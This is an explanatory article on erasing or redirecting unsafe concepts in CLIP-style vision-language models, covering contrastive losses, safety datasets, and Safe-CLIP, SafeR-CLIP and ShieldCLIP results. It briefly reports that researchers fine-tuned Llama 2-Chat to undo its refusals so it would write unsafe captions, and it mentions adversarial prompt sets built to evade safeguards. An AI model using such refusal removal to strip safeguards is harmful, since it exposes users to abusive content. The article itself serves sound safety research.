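# Erasing or Recognising Unsafe Concepts in Vision-Language Models

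## Image-text models, unsafe content and the dispute

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that works on images and text together. One example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021 and which many other systems reuse as a component. Its image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Its text encoder is a second neural network that turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.

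OpenAI took CLIP's training pairs from the open web, which contains pornography, gore and abuse. A search engine or image generator that relies on CLIP can therefore return such material, sometimes to people who did not ask for it. Some researchers retrain CLIP until it stops responding to unsafe content. Others train it to keep unsafe content in a separate region of its embedding space, or leave it unchanged and add a separate classifier. The choice is contested largely because some people use these systems to find unsafe content as part of their job.

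### Training on matching pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, assembled 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP. They drew up 500,000 search terms, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term. They used the text already accompanying each picture as its label, rather than having the pictures labelled for the purpose.

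Training runs in batches of N image-caption pairs. The encoders compute an embedding for each image and each caption, and the program compares every image with every caption using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

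Three pairs give nine comparisons. Suppose that early in training they come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | "a dog on a path" | "a bowl of soup" | "a bicycle on a path" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| soup photo | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.10 |
| bicycle photo | 0.25 | 0.05 | **0.20** |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The dog and soup photos are already closest to their own captions, but the bicycle photo is closer to the dog caption than to its own, perhaps because both scenes contain a path. To turn this into a single quantity that training can push down, the program treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which caption belongs to this picture?) and each column as the reverse question. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

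$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Training also adjusts $\tau$, starting from 0.07. At that value, the model assigns a probability of 0.77 to the correct caption for the dog photo and 0.90 to the correct caption for the soup photo. For the bicycle photo, it assigns only 0.32 to the correct caption and 0.65 to the dog caption. The batch loss is about 0.47, and most of it comes from the bicycle, so the next weight update mainly moves the bicycle photo towards its own caption and away from the dog's.

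Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about a billion false pairings. The loss contains no term for whether a picture is harmful. A photograph of a stabbing and a caption describing it are a true pair like any other, so CLIP places them closer together as it gets better at its task.

### What people build on it

Search is the most direct use. An operator computes the embeddings of a picture library once and stores them. When a user types a query, the text encoder embeds it, and the system returns the pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. The same procedure can find the captions that fit a given picture.

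Zero-shot classification sorts images into classes without any training on those classes. The user writes a sentence for each class name, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the program picks the class whose sentence is nearest to the image. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million of those photographs. Radford and colleagues found CLIP much weaker at counting objects and reading satellite images. Anyone who retrains CLIP for safety can measure zero-shot accuracy before and after to see how much general ability the model has lost.

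Image generators such as Stable Diffusion v1.4 use CLIP's text encoder, which turns the prompt into an embedding. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The embedding steers this removal. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures in words, uses CLIP's image encoder instead. The encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model writes the answer from them.

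The developers of both systems trained them to work with the embeddings of the original CLIP. A safer replacement encoder must therefore give harmless inputs roughly the same embeddings as before, or the generator and the language model will receive embeddings they weren't trained to use. This dependence is also why researchers work on the encoder. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unsafe association in CLIP's embeddings can persist in every system that takes its features from them.

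### Unsafe content and how it gets in

Large image-text collections come from automatic web crawling. The best-known public example is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION compiled from billions of web images and their captions. Filters catch some of the unsafe material, but Yousaf and colleagues consider thorough cleaning computationally infeasible at that scale.

In one comparison, partial cleaning of the training data did not remove a model's ability to match unsafe words with unsafe pictures. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) compared the original CLIP with a model of the same size trained on DataComp-1B, a web collection filtered to remove unsafe items. Each model used unsafe captions to search a set of 1,000 real unsafe images and 10,000 random pictures from the web. When the unsafe images showed nudity, the original returned one of them first in 57.1% of cases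 and the DataComp model in 55.6%. When they came from a psychological database of morally negative scenes, such as harm and discrimination, the DataComp model did so more often, in 64.0% of cases against 47.8%. Part of this difference may be because the DataComp model is better at search in general. On harmless captions, it finds the right picture first 46.7% of the time, compared with 36.8% for CLIP.

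Most of this research defines unsafe content using twenty categories from work by Schramowski and colleagues on safer image generation: abuse, blood, bodily fluids, brutality, cruelty, drug use, harassment, harm, hate, humiliation, illegal activity, nudity, obscene gestures, sexual content, suffering, suicide, theft, vandalism, violence and weapons. The papers often call the whole set NSFW ("not safe for work"). For some experiments, Poppi and colleagues group the twenty into seven broader categories, but the grouping is rough. Suffering and humiliation go under violence, and weapons go under illegal activity.

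These words name topics without setting a threshold for what is unsafe, so "blood" covers both a surgical photograph and a murder scene. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, call a closed definition of safety infeasible and treat their categories as an approximation. They extend the list from 20 to 28, adding discrimination, extremist ideologies, slurs, body shaming, mental health issues, shocking content, vulgar humour and substance abuse. They chose these by sorting 578 specific harmful concepts into 30 clusters and picking the eight least similar to the existing categories, as measured by CLIP. Results based on different lists are therefore not strictly comparable, even when both papers use the word "unsafe".

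### The ViSU dataset

To retrain CLIP on unsafe content, researchers need examples of it, ideally each paired with a harmless counterpart. No such collection existed, so Poppi and colleagues created ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe). It consists of quadruplets, each containing a safe image, its safe caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. There are 165,000 quadruplets for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

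The safe half comes from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. To produce the unsafe captions, the team fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2-Chat, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse such requests, on 100 hand-picked pairs of safe and unsafe sentences. This was enough to undo the refusals. A second round of training improved the match between the safe and unsafe captions. The model wrote two unsafe versions of a caption, and a program scored each by its CLIP similarity to the original, adding a point if GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged it unsafe. Training then favoured the higher-scoring version. To spread the results over the twenty categories, the team gave the model a randomly chosen category to inject into each caption. A publicly available diffusion model with a strong tendency to produce unsafe pictures then generated an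 image from each unsafe caption.

GPT-3.5 classed 9.3% of the model's rewritten captions as unsafe before any of this fine-tuning and 79.1% afterwards. Twenty people also rated 1,000 quadruplets and found 89.6% of the generated captions unsafe, but only 73.2% of the generated images. ViSU counts all of them as unsafe, a fault that later datasets set out to correct. The team gives the captions to verified researchers on request and withholds the unsafe images.

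In one pair of captions from the dataset, the safe caption describes a boy sticking a fork into a stack of pancakes, and the unsafe one describes a boy stabbing his mother with a knife while she sleeps. The two scenes share little beyond a boy and a pointed utensil. The full quadruplet adds the COCO photograph of the pancakes and a synthetic picture of the stabbing.

### Scoring a search and scoring a classifier

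The basic score for search is recall at 1 (R@1), the share of queries whose correct match is the first item returned. R@10 and R@20 accept the correct match anywhere in the first ten or twenty items. The correct match depends on the test. The table applies the main tests to the pancake quadruplet and adds the original CLIP's R@1 over all test captions, as reported in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025).

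| Test | Query | Images to search | Correct first result | Original CLIP, R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe only | pancake caption | safe | pancake photo | 36.8% |
| unsafe-to-safe | stabbing caption | safe and unsafe | pancake photo | 2.0% |
| unsafe-to-unsafe | stabbing caption | safe and unsafe | stabbing picture | 68.4% |

Each test also has a reverse version, with an image as the query and captions to search. Unsafe-to-unsafe retrieval has an easier version in which all the searchable items are unsafe, and CLIP scores 73.1% on it. CLIP does better on unsafe captions than on safe ones, probably because a diffusion model generated each unsafe image in ViSU from its caption, whereas the safe captions, from COCO, are short human descriptions that may fit several photographs.

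The unsafe-to-safe test measures whether the system finds one designated counterpart, so a search can return harmless pictures most of the time and still score low. If the stabbing caption brings up a harmless photograph of a different breakfast, the test records a failure, just as it does when the stabbing picture comes up. The test with real unsafe images avoids this problem because it counts only how often the first result is unsafe.

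A classifier that labels items as safe or unsafe can make two kinds of error. Flagging the pancake photo is a false positive, and passing the stabbing picture is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it passes. Most classifiers produce a score and flag whatever scores above a cut-off, so an operator can move the cut-off to lower one rate while raising the other. When Poppi and colleagues raised the cut-off of their model, HySAC, from 0.51 to 0.55 on a test set of 442 images, the false positive rate fell from 53.6% to 2.0% and the false negative rate rose from zero to 38.4%. No mix of safe and unsafe images is consistent with both these rates and the accuracies reported with them, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values.

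The effect of a classifier's error rates depends on how rare unsafe images are. If 100 images in a library of 10,000 are unsafe, a classifier with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10% would flag 90 of the unsafe images and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. More than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

### The same query from two people

If a member of the public types the stabbing caption into a photo library's search box, the operator would like the search to return something harmless, or nothing. But a moderator at the company might type the same words to look for copies of such a picture after a user reports it. The moderator needs any copies to appear at the top of the results in order to find and remove them, so a harmless substitute, such as a photograph of pancakes, would not help.

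The text encoder computes the same embedding whether a member of the public or a moderator types the query, because the words carry no information about who typed them. If the rest of the system also treats the two searches alike, they return the same list, and only one item can be first in it. The two R@1 scores on the mixed library, unsafe-to-safe and unsafe-to-unsafe, therefore cannot add up to more than 100%. The original CLIP's ranking suits the moderator, but any retraining that moves the harmless photo to the top for the public also moves it to the top for the moderator, unless the system receives some signal about which list to produce.

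In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi and colleagues give priority to the first searcher. They put the protection into the model's weights so that nobody can switch it off by editing the surrounding code. In the HySAC paper, Poppi and colleagues object that a model which has unlearned unsafe content is worse at telling it from safe content, and argue that users should be able to expose such content as well as avoid it. Tobia Poppi, Lorenzo Baraldi and Rita Cucchiara co-wrote both papers, and all three returned to redirecting unsafe inputs in *ShieldCLIP* in September 2026, so the two sides of the dispute are not separate groups of researchers.

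Part of the dispute is about who holds the model. A company that runs the search on its own servers can check whether a moderator has logged in and choose which results to show. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can remove that check, and only what is in the weights still constrains the results. The other part is about measuring how much of a model's ability to recognise a stabbing remains after it has learned to return harmless content, such as pancakes, instead.

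Erasure, as in Safe-CLIP, fine-tunes CLIP so that the stabbing caption gets almost the same embedding as the pancake caption. Explicit representation, as in HySAC, fine-tunes CLIP to place safe and unsafe items in distinct regions, so the system can move a query towards either region before it searches. A guard classifier is a separate model that labels queries, stored images or outputs as safe or unsafe and leaves OpenAI's released CLIP weights unchanged.

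## The case for erasing unsafe concepts

Many systems use the same CLIP encoders, so developers who protect each system separately solve the same problem repeatedly. Supporters of erasure would rather repair the encoders once. Developers can then put the repaired encoders into existing systems without retraining the rest of each system or filtering every query.

Poppi and colleagues, who made Safe-CLIP, compare it with two ways of protecting an image generator from outside the encoder. A developer can run a classifier over the finished pictures and discard those it flags, or can intervene while the diffusion model removes noise. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), for example, steers the noise removal away from a written list of unsafe concepts. Anyone with a copy of the program can delete the code for either protection, whereas Safe-CLIP's protection is in the weights.

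Safe-CLIP's fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves CLIP's original weight matrices unchanged and learns small corrections to add to them. Before release, the developer adds the corrections and distributes only the combined weights, so a recipient can't easily recover the originals.

This is weak protection for CLIP itself, because OpenAI has already published the original weights. Someone who wants Stable Diffusion to respond to unsafe prompts can download the original text encoder and put it back. The argument is stronger for an encoder that its developer has not yet released, and Poppi and colleagues suggest applying their method before release. They advise against first removing all unsafe content from the training data, because redirection only works on a model that has already learned about such content.

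### How Safe-CLIP redirects unsafe inputs

Imagine a cleaning function $c$ that deletes whatever is unsafe in a caption and keeps the rest. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the text encoder during fine-tuning, $\mathcal{T}_0$ for a frozen copy of the original, and $t^\star$ for an unsafe caption. Safe-CLIP's training aims for

$$\mathcal{T}(t^\star)\approx\mathcal{T}(c(t^\star))\approx\mathcal{T}_0(c(t^\star))$$

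where ≈ means high cosine similarity. Under the left half of this condition, the unsafe caption and its cleaned version get nearly the same embedding. Under the right half, that embedding stays close to the one the original CLIP gives the cleaned version, which is why Stable Diffusion can use the new encoder without retraining. The image encoder $\mathcal{V}$ has to meet the same condition for unsafe images.

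No such cleaning function exists, so the safe half of each ViSU quadruplet serves as the cleaned version of the unsafe half. For example, the pancake caption is used as the cleaned version of the stabbing caption.

Safe-CLIP's four losses combine two simpler formulas. One of them pulls each embedding $x_i$ towards a partner $y_i$:

$$A(x,y)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,y_i)$$

The other, $C(x,y)$, is twice CLIP's training loss, with $\cos(x_i,y_j)$ as the similarity $s_{ij}$. Unlike $A$, it also pushes each item away from the other items' partners in the batch.

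With $t$ and $v$ for the safe caption and photo, and $t^\star$ and $v^\star$ for the unsafe caption and image, the losses are:

$$L_{\text{redir},1}=C(\mathcal{T}(t^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(v))+C(\mathcal{V}(v^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t))$$

$$L_{\text{redir},2}=A(\mathcal{T}(t^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t))+A(\mathcal{V}(v^\star),\mathcal{V}_0(v))$$

$$L_{\text{pres},1}=A(\mathcal{T}(t),\mathcal{T}_0(t))+A(\mathcal{V}(v),\mathcal{V}_0(v))$$

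$$L_{\text{pres},2}=C(\mathcal{T}(t),\mathcal{V}_0(v))+C(\mathcal{V}(v),\mathcal{T}_0(t))$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of all four losses. For the pancake quadruplet, the two redirection losses move both the stabbing caption and the synthetic picture of the stabbing towards the original embeddings of the pancake photo and the pancake caption. The two preservation losses keep the pancake photo and caption where the original CLIP put them, and keep them matched to each other.

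Every loss term compares the output of an encoder in training with that of a frozen one. If both encoders could change, training could also lower the redirection losses by moving the pancake embedding towards the stabbing embedding, and harmless inputs would drift away from their original embeddings.

### Searching with the repaired encoder

In the unsafe-to-safe test on ViSU, Safe-CLIP found the safe counterpart more often than the original CLIP, whether the query was a caption or an image:

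| Model | Unsafe caption, R@1 | Unsafe caption, R@20 | Unsafe image, R@1 | Unsafe image, R@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.0% | 33.2% | 4.5% | 40.6% |
| DataComp-1B model | 1.6% | 35.6% | 5.5% | 44.9% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 58.0% | 19.1% | 71.1% |

Safe-CLIP's R@1 of 8.0% excludes searches that returned a different harmless photo. In the later ShieldCLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues found that the first result for unsafe captions from ViSU was harmful in 90.9% of searches with the original CLIP and 51.4% with Safe-CLIP. Together, these figures suggest that Safe-CLIP returns the designated photo first for about 8% of unsafe captions, another safe photo for about 40%, and an unsafe one for the remaining half.

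This test is hard because the library contains a synthetic picture of the query. With real unsafe images, which have no such link to the query, Safe-CLIP ranked one first in 8.4% to 16.7% of searches.

The DataComp model did no better than the original CLIP at finding safe counterparts from captions, and only slightly better from images. Low scores here do not show that filtering failed, because nothing in the model's training would link a stabbing to a plate of pancakes. But the model also returned real unsafe images about as often as CLIP did, so on both tests its filtered data was a poor substitute for redirection.

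Safe-CLIP also got better at harmless searches. Given a safe photo, it ranked the right caption first in 45.3% of cases, compared with 39.8% for the original CLIP. Poppi and colleagues trained another version without redirection, using only the preservation losses and the safe half of ViSU, and it reached 48.1%, so redirection lowered the score by about three points. The improvement probably comes from training on COCO captions, which are also the captions in the test.

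Without the two losses based on $A$, the model still retrieved the counterparts of unsafe captions about as often (8.2%), but the score for unsafe images fell from 19.1% to 13.7%. The score for harmless image-to-text search also fell, to 41.5%. These losses, which pull each embedding directly towards its partner, therefore seem to matter most for the image encoder.

The method also worked on a larger encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, trained on a public web collection. Its unsafe-to-safe R@1 rose from 1.5% to 13.6% for captions and from 4.9% to 20.8% for images. On harmless captions, its R@1 fell from 49.9% to 48.3%.

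### Generating pictures and captions

To test whether the encoder fits existing generators, Poppi and colleagues put it into Stable Diffusion v1.4 in place of the original text encoder and changed nothing else. They prompted the generator with the unsafe captions from ViSU and with I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators and that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. They generated five pictures per prompt and checked them with the classifiers NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which covers a broader range of disturbing content.

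With the new encoder, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU captions, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. ViSU is the easier test because the same language model wrote its test captions and Safe-CLIP's training captions. I2P prompts are also less openly unsafe. GPT-3.5 classed only 13.9% of them as unsafe, a far smaller share than for ViSU's captions. Even if every flagged prompt had produced only unsafe pictures, more than half of the original generator's unsafe pictures must have come from prompts that GPT-3.5 classed as safe. An encoder trained to remove unsafe content from text can remove little from such prompts.

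SLD, which works during generation, did better than Safe-CLIP on I2P, where its strongest setting cut the share of unsafe pictures to 13.5%. On ViSU captions, that setting left 5.6% unsafe, more than Safe-CLIP did. It also did more damage to picture quality on harmless prompts. FID, a standard measure of quality, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. On COCO captions, FID was 14.7 for the original generator, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP and 19.2 with the strongest SLD setting. On this evidence, Safe-CLIP preserves quality better but offers less protection against prompts that people actually write.

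With Stable Diffusion v1.4, adding Safe-CLIP to the strongest SLD reduced unsafe pictures on I2P only from 13.5% to 13.0%. With v2.0, it increased them from 12.4% to 16.6%. A developer who already uses strong guidance therefore can't assume that a repaired encoder will add protection.

The team tested the image encoder by putting it into LLaVA and asking for descriptions of real unsafe images. The share of descriptions that GPT-3.5 judged unsafe fell from 62.6% to 26.7% for images from NudeNet's training data, and from 22.2% to 11.7% for images from SMID, the psychological database of morally negative scenes. With LLaVA 1.6, a later version, the drop on the NudeNet images was larger, from 66.4% to 10.0%.

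With the new encoder, LLaVA 1.5 also became somewhat worse at ordinary questions. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.4% on AI2D, a test on diagrams, and from 87.0% to 82.8% on POPE, which checks whether a model describes objects that are not in the picture.

A description can also count as safe because it is wrong. In one example from the ShieldCLIP paper, the original LLaVA describes a sink full of red liquid that looks like blood and infers that someone has been injured. With Safe-CLIP, it describes a spoon and a toothbrush floating in dirty water. The second description would not upset a casual user, but a moderator who relied on it would miss the apparent blood and the possible injury.

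### Choosing a closer safe target

Yousaf and colleagues share the aim of erasure but argue that Safe-CLIP does avoidable damage, including a loss of about 22 percentage points in zero-shot accuracy. They blame the way it pairs unsafe content with safe targets. In ViSU, the safe counterpart of "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" is a caption about a bundt cake next to some fruit. Another caption in the dataset, about a kid sitting at a table with some food, is much closer in meaning. Safe-CLIP's training pulls the gun caption towards the cake. If the photo of the kid is in the same batch, the contrastive formula $C$ also pushes the gun caption away from it, as though it were a wrong answer.

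It isn't clear how often ViSU's pairs are this bad. Human raters in the Safe-CLIP study found the safe and unsafe captions coherent with each other in 82.8% of cases, so the gun and the cake may be one of the worse pairs. But raters can find a pair coherent even when a much better match is available.

SafeR-CLIP instead chooses the targets by similarity. Before training, it uses the original text encoder to compare each unsafe caption with every safe caption in the dataset. It keeps the most similar safe caption, $\hat{t}$, and its photo, $\hat{v}$. These replace ViSU's designated counterparts in the redirection losses.

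Yousaf and colleagues also stopped using the rest of the batch as wrong answers during redirection. For each unsafe image, the only item to move away from is the image's own unsafe caption:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{\cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(t_i^\star))-\cos(\mathcal{V}(v_i^\star),\mathcal{T}_0(\hat{t}_i))}\right)$$

Suppose an unsafe image has a similarity of 0.30 to its unsafe caption and 0.10 to the chosen safe one (invented numbers). The loss is then about 0.80. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to about 0.60. The formula leaves out the rest of the batch, so the kid at the table no longer counts as a wrong answer. A corresponding loss does the same for unsafe captions. SafeR-CLIP keeps the direct pull $A$ towards the new targets and uses Safe-CLIP's preservation losses unchanged.

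The order of training differs as well. The program sorts the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how similar the two captions are. It uses only the easy pairs in the first pass through the data, adds the medium ones in the second, and includes all the pairs in the remaining seven. The aim is to make small moves in the embedding space before large ones.

Yousaf and colleagues also built a cleaner test set, NSFWCaps. They started with captions from NoCaps, a collection of photographs that shows many objects missing from COCO, and used a language model to add something unsafe to each caption while keeping the rest. For instance, the model added a handgun next to the vase in a caption about a vase of white flowers on a table. A diffusion model generated images from the unsafe captions, and NudeNet and Q16 filtered out the harmless ones. From about 4,500 candidates, the team kept the 1,000 whose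 safe and unsafe captions were most alike, choosing within each of the twenty categories. The pairs have an average similarity of 0.81, as measured by another CLIP-like model, compared with 0.62 for ViSU.

The table gives the unsafe-to-safe R@1 on both test sets. Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with their own settings for this comparison.

| Model | ViSU, caption query | ViSU, image query | NSFWCaps, caption query | NSFWCaps, image query |
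|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.8% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| Safe-CLIP, retrained | 14.5% | 23.8% | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 27.9% | 24.6% | 79.5% | 72.3% |

On NSFWCaps, SafeR-CLIP finds the right safe photo for 81.8% of safe captions, and almost as often for unsafe ones. For example, the caption describing a vase with a handgun leads to the photo of the vase. On ViSU, the gain is large for captions but less than one point for images.

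NSFWCaps suits SafeR-CLIP particularly well because its safe and unsafe pairs were selected for high similarity, and SafeR-CLIP learns to send unsafe inputs to the most similar safe item. The results therefore show that SafeR-CLIP works when a close safe alternative exists. Many unsafe queries won't have one, because removing the unsafe part leaves very little to search for.

The retrained Safe-CLIP also scores 14.5% on ViSU captions, where the original paper reported 8.0%. Changes in learning rate, batch size and training length may explain much of the gap, so comparing SafeR-CLIP's 27.9% with the original 8.0% would exaggerate the effect of the new losses.

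In its developers' image generation test, SafeR-CLIP offered almost no more protection than the retrained Safe-CLIP. On I2P, 16.0% of pictures were unsafe with SafeR-CLIP and 16.1% with Safe-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP did better in LLaVA, where 25.4% of the descriptions of NudeNet images were unsafe, compared with 31.5% for Safe-CLIP.

Picture quality is a bigger problem for the claim that SafeR-CLIP preserves what CLIP had learned. When Poppi and colleagues tested it for the ShieldCLIP paper, Stable Diffusion's FID on harmless COCO captions worsened from 14.7 to 25.4, compared with 15.7 for Safe-CLIP. The generated pictures also matched their captions less well. Poppi and colleagues developed two rival methods, so an independent test would be useful. Still, closer targets seem to have preserved CLIP's ability to classify images but not the quality of pictures generated using its text encoder.

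### Labelling the caption and the image separately

ShieldCLIP addresses an error that both earlier methods inherit from ViSU, which labels every generated item as unsafe. A caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture of surgery. Redirecting the office picture during training damages the model's handling of offices without making it safer. Tobia Poppi, a joint first author of ShieldCLIP, was also the first author of HySAC.

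The new dataset, ViSUv2, has 195,000 quadruplets, built from photographs in COCO and Flickr30k, a similar collection. For each safe caption, the program found the 50 most similar of 578 harmful concepts and picked one at random. A language model, Llama 3.1, rewrote the caption around that concept, and one of two diffusion models generated a picture from the new caption. Llama 3.1 then labelled the caption as safe or unsafe. The picture counted as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16 flagged it.

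Each generated pair falls into one of four cases, and ShieldCLIP treats each case differently:

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 8.8% | keeps both at their original embeddings |
| safe | unsafe | 8.4% | keeps the caption, and moves the image towards the real photo and the generated caption |
| unsafe | safe | 30.5% | keeps the image, and moves the caption towards the real caption and the generated image |
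| unsafe | unsafe | 52.3% | moves both towards their real counterparts, and keeps them matched to each other |

The first three rows add up to 47.7%. In all of these pairs, a method that treats every generated item as unsafe would redirect at least one harmless item.

That percentage depends on the automatic labels, which are far from perfect. Poppi and colleagues had three annotators check each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the automatic label for 86% of the captions and 81% of the images. Some of the pairs counted as mixed are therefore labelling mistakes, and 47.7% is a rough figure. The objection would still hold, though, unless mixed pairs were far rarer than that.

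ShieldCLIP reuses the formulas $A$ and $C$. With $\bar{t}$ and $\bar{v}$ for the generated caption and image, the new parts are a loss for mixed pairs and a coherence loss for pairs that are unsafe on both sides:

$$L_{\text{mix}}=\underbrace{C(\mathcal{V}(\bar v),\mathcal{T}_0(\bar t))}_{\text{only the image is unsafe}}+\underbrace{C(\mathcal{T}(\bar t),\mathcal{V}_0(\bar v))}_{\text{only the caption is unsafe}}$$

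$$L_{\text{coh}}=\underbrace{C(\mathcal{T}(\bar t),\mathcal{V}(\bar v))}_{\text{both are unsafe}}$$

In the mixed loss, the safe item goes through a frozen encoder, so only the unsafe item's embedding can move. For example, the harmless office picture paired with the fraud caption keeps its original embedding. The caption moves towards the real caption it came from and towards the picture, which already shows roughly the same scene. The coherence loss lets both items' embeddings move because both need to change.

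### What ShieldCLIP gained

Poppi and colleagues searched mixed libraries with unsafe queries and counted how often the first result was harmful:

| Model | ViSU, caption query | ViSU, image query | ViSUv2, caption query | ViSUv2, image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 90.9% | 90.5% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 51.4% | 57.7% | 62.9% | 71.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 37.1% | 17.7% | 21.0% | 23.1% |
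| ShieldCLIP | 14.4% | 22.6% | 3.5% | 20.8% |

The improvement is clearest for caption queries. For image queries, ShieldCLIP is only slightly ahead of SafeR-CLIP on ViSUv2 and behind it on ViSU. About one in five unsafe images still retrieves an unsafe caption first.

ShieldCLIP's results with Stable Diffusion v1.4 are the strongest evidence for erasure so far. The next table compares the share of unsafe pictures that each of the three papers measured on I2P.

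| Protection | Safe-CLIP paper | SafeR-CLIP paper | ShieldCLIP paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| Strongest SLD | 13.5% | 12.1% | 11.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.2% | 16.1% (retrained) | 21.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | – | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| ShieldCLIP | – | – | 3.5% |

The three papers report fairly similar results for the unprotected generator and for SLD, so the drop to 3.5% is much larger than the variation between their test set-ups. It also reverses the earlier finding that guidance during generation beats a repaired encoder on prompts people write themselves. The lead over other recent work is smaller, since DES, which also fine-tunes the text encoder, left 3.9% unsafe in the same test.

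With SDXL, a larger generator with two text encoders, ShieldCLIP reduced the share of unsafe pictures on I2P from 33.6% to 4.6%. DES reduced it to 16.3%, but the comparison is not quite fair because, for one of the encoders, its developers had released only a version aimed at sexual content.

NudeNet and Q16 had both labelled the training images and judged the results, so ShieldCLIP might merely have learned to avoid whatever those two classifiers detect. The gain held when the team judged all the pictures again with LlavaGuard, a safety model not used in the labelling, so it is not an artefact of the labelling. LlavaGuard flagged 24.8% of the original generator's pictures on I2P, 11.5% with Safe-CLIP and 1.8% with ShieldCLIP.

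ShieldCLIP also worked against prompts that researchers had written to get past safety measures. On one such set, Ring-A-Bell, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 62.5% to zero as measured by NudeNet and Q16, and from 67.5% to 1.3% as measured by LlavaGuard.

The gains in LLaVA's descriptions are modest by comparison. On NudeNet images, 12.5% of descriptions were unsafe with ShieldCLIP and 14.6% with Safe-CLIP, against 58.6% with the original encoder. On SMID, ShieldCLIP did slightly worse (2.5%) than the earlier Safe-CLIP (2.3%) and SafeR-CLIP (2.2%).

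Twenty people also compared ShieldCLIP's pictures side by side with those of other methods, without knowing which method had produced which picture. They made 1,200 comparisons, divided equally between Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and SafetyDPO, a method that fine-tunes the generator. ShieldCLIP won 88% to 90% of the preferences for safety and 74% to 78% for keeping the rest of the prompt's meaning. The team counted each tie as half a win for each side, so we can't tell from these figures how often people saw no difference. All the prompts came from the test part of ViSUv2, which resembles ShieldCLIP's training data more closely than its rivals' training data.

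### Better data or better losses

ShieldCLIP changed both the dataset and the losses, so either could explain its results. To separate their effects, Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP on both ViSU and ViSUv2. They added separate caption and image labels to ViSU using the ViSUv2 procedure. When they trained Safe-CLIP on ViSUv2, they ignored the labels and treated all generated content as unsafe.

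| Method | Training data | Harmful first result, ViSUv2 captions | Harmful first result, ViSU captions | Unsafe pictures, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | ViSU | 62.9% | 51.4% | 21.8% |
| ShieldCLIP | ViSU | 34.5% | 34.0% | 7.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | ViSUv2 | 34.9% | 46.9% | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | ViSUv2 | 3.5% | 14.4% | 3.5% |

For image generation, the new data alone helps nearly as much as the new losses alone, so anyone who already has a Safe-CLIP training program could get most of the improvement by training on ViSUv2. For search, the two changes contribute about equally on ViSUv2 captions, but on ViSU captions the new data helps little without the new losses.

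In a further test, the team kept the rest of ShieldCLIP and treated every generated item as unsafe. Harmful first results for ViSUv2 captions rose from 3.5% to 14.1%, and unsafe pictures on I2P rose from 3.5% to 6.7%. This is probably because redirecting harmless items blurs the distinction the encoder has to learn between items that should move and items that should stay. If so, erasure works better when unsafe content is accurately labelled in the training data, which requires a person or classifier to recognise it first.

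Removing the coherence loss had a smaller effect on search, raising harmful first results for ViSUv2 captions from 3.5% to 5.3%. On I2P, unsafe pictures rose to 6.0%. Replacing all the contrastive terms with the direct pull $A$ badly damaged the model. Unsafe captions then never returned a harmful image first, but unsafe images returned a harmful caption every time, and FID rose to 80.3. Pulling items towards their targets one at a time does not keep the text and image encoders aligned.

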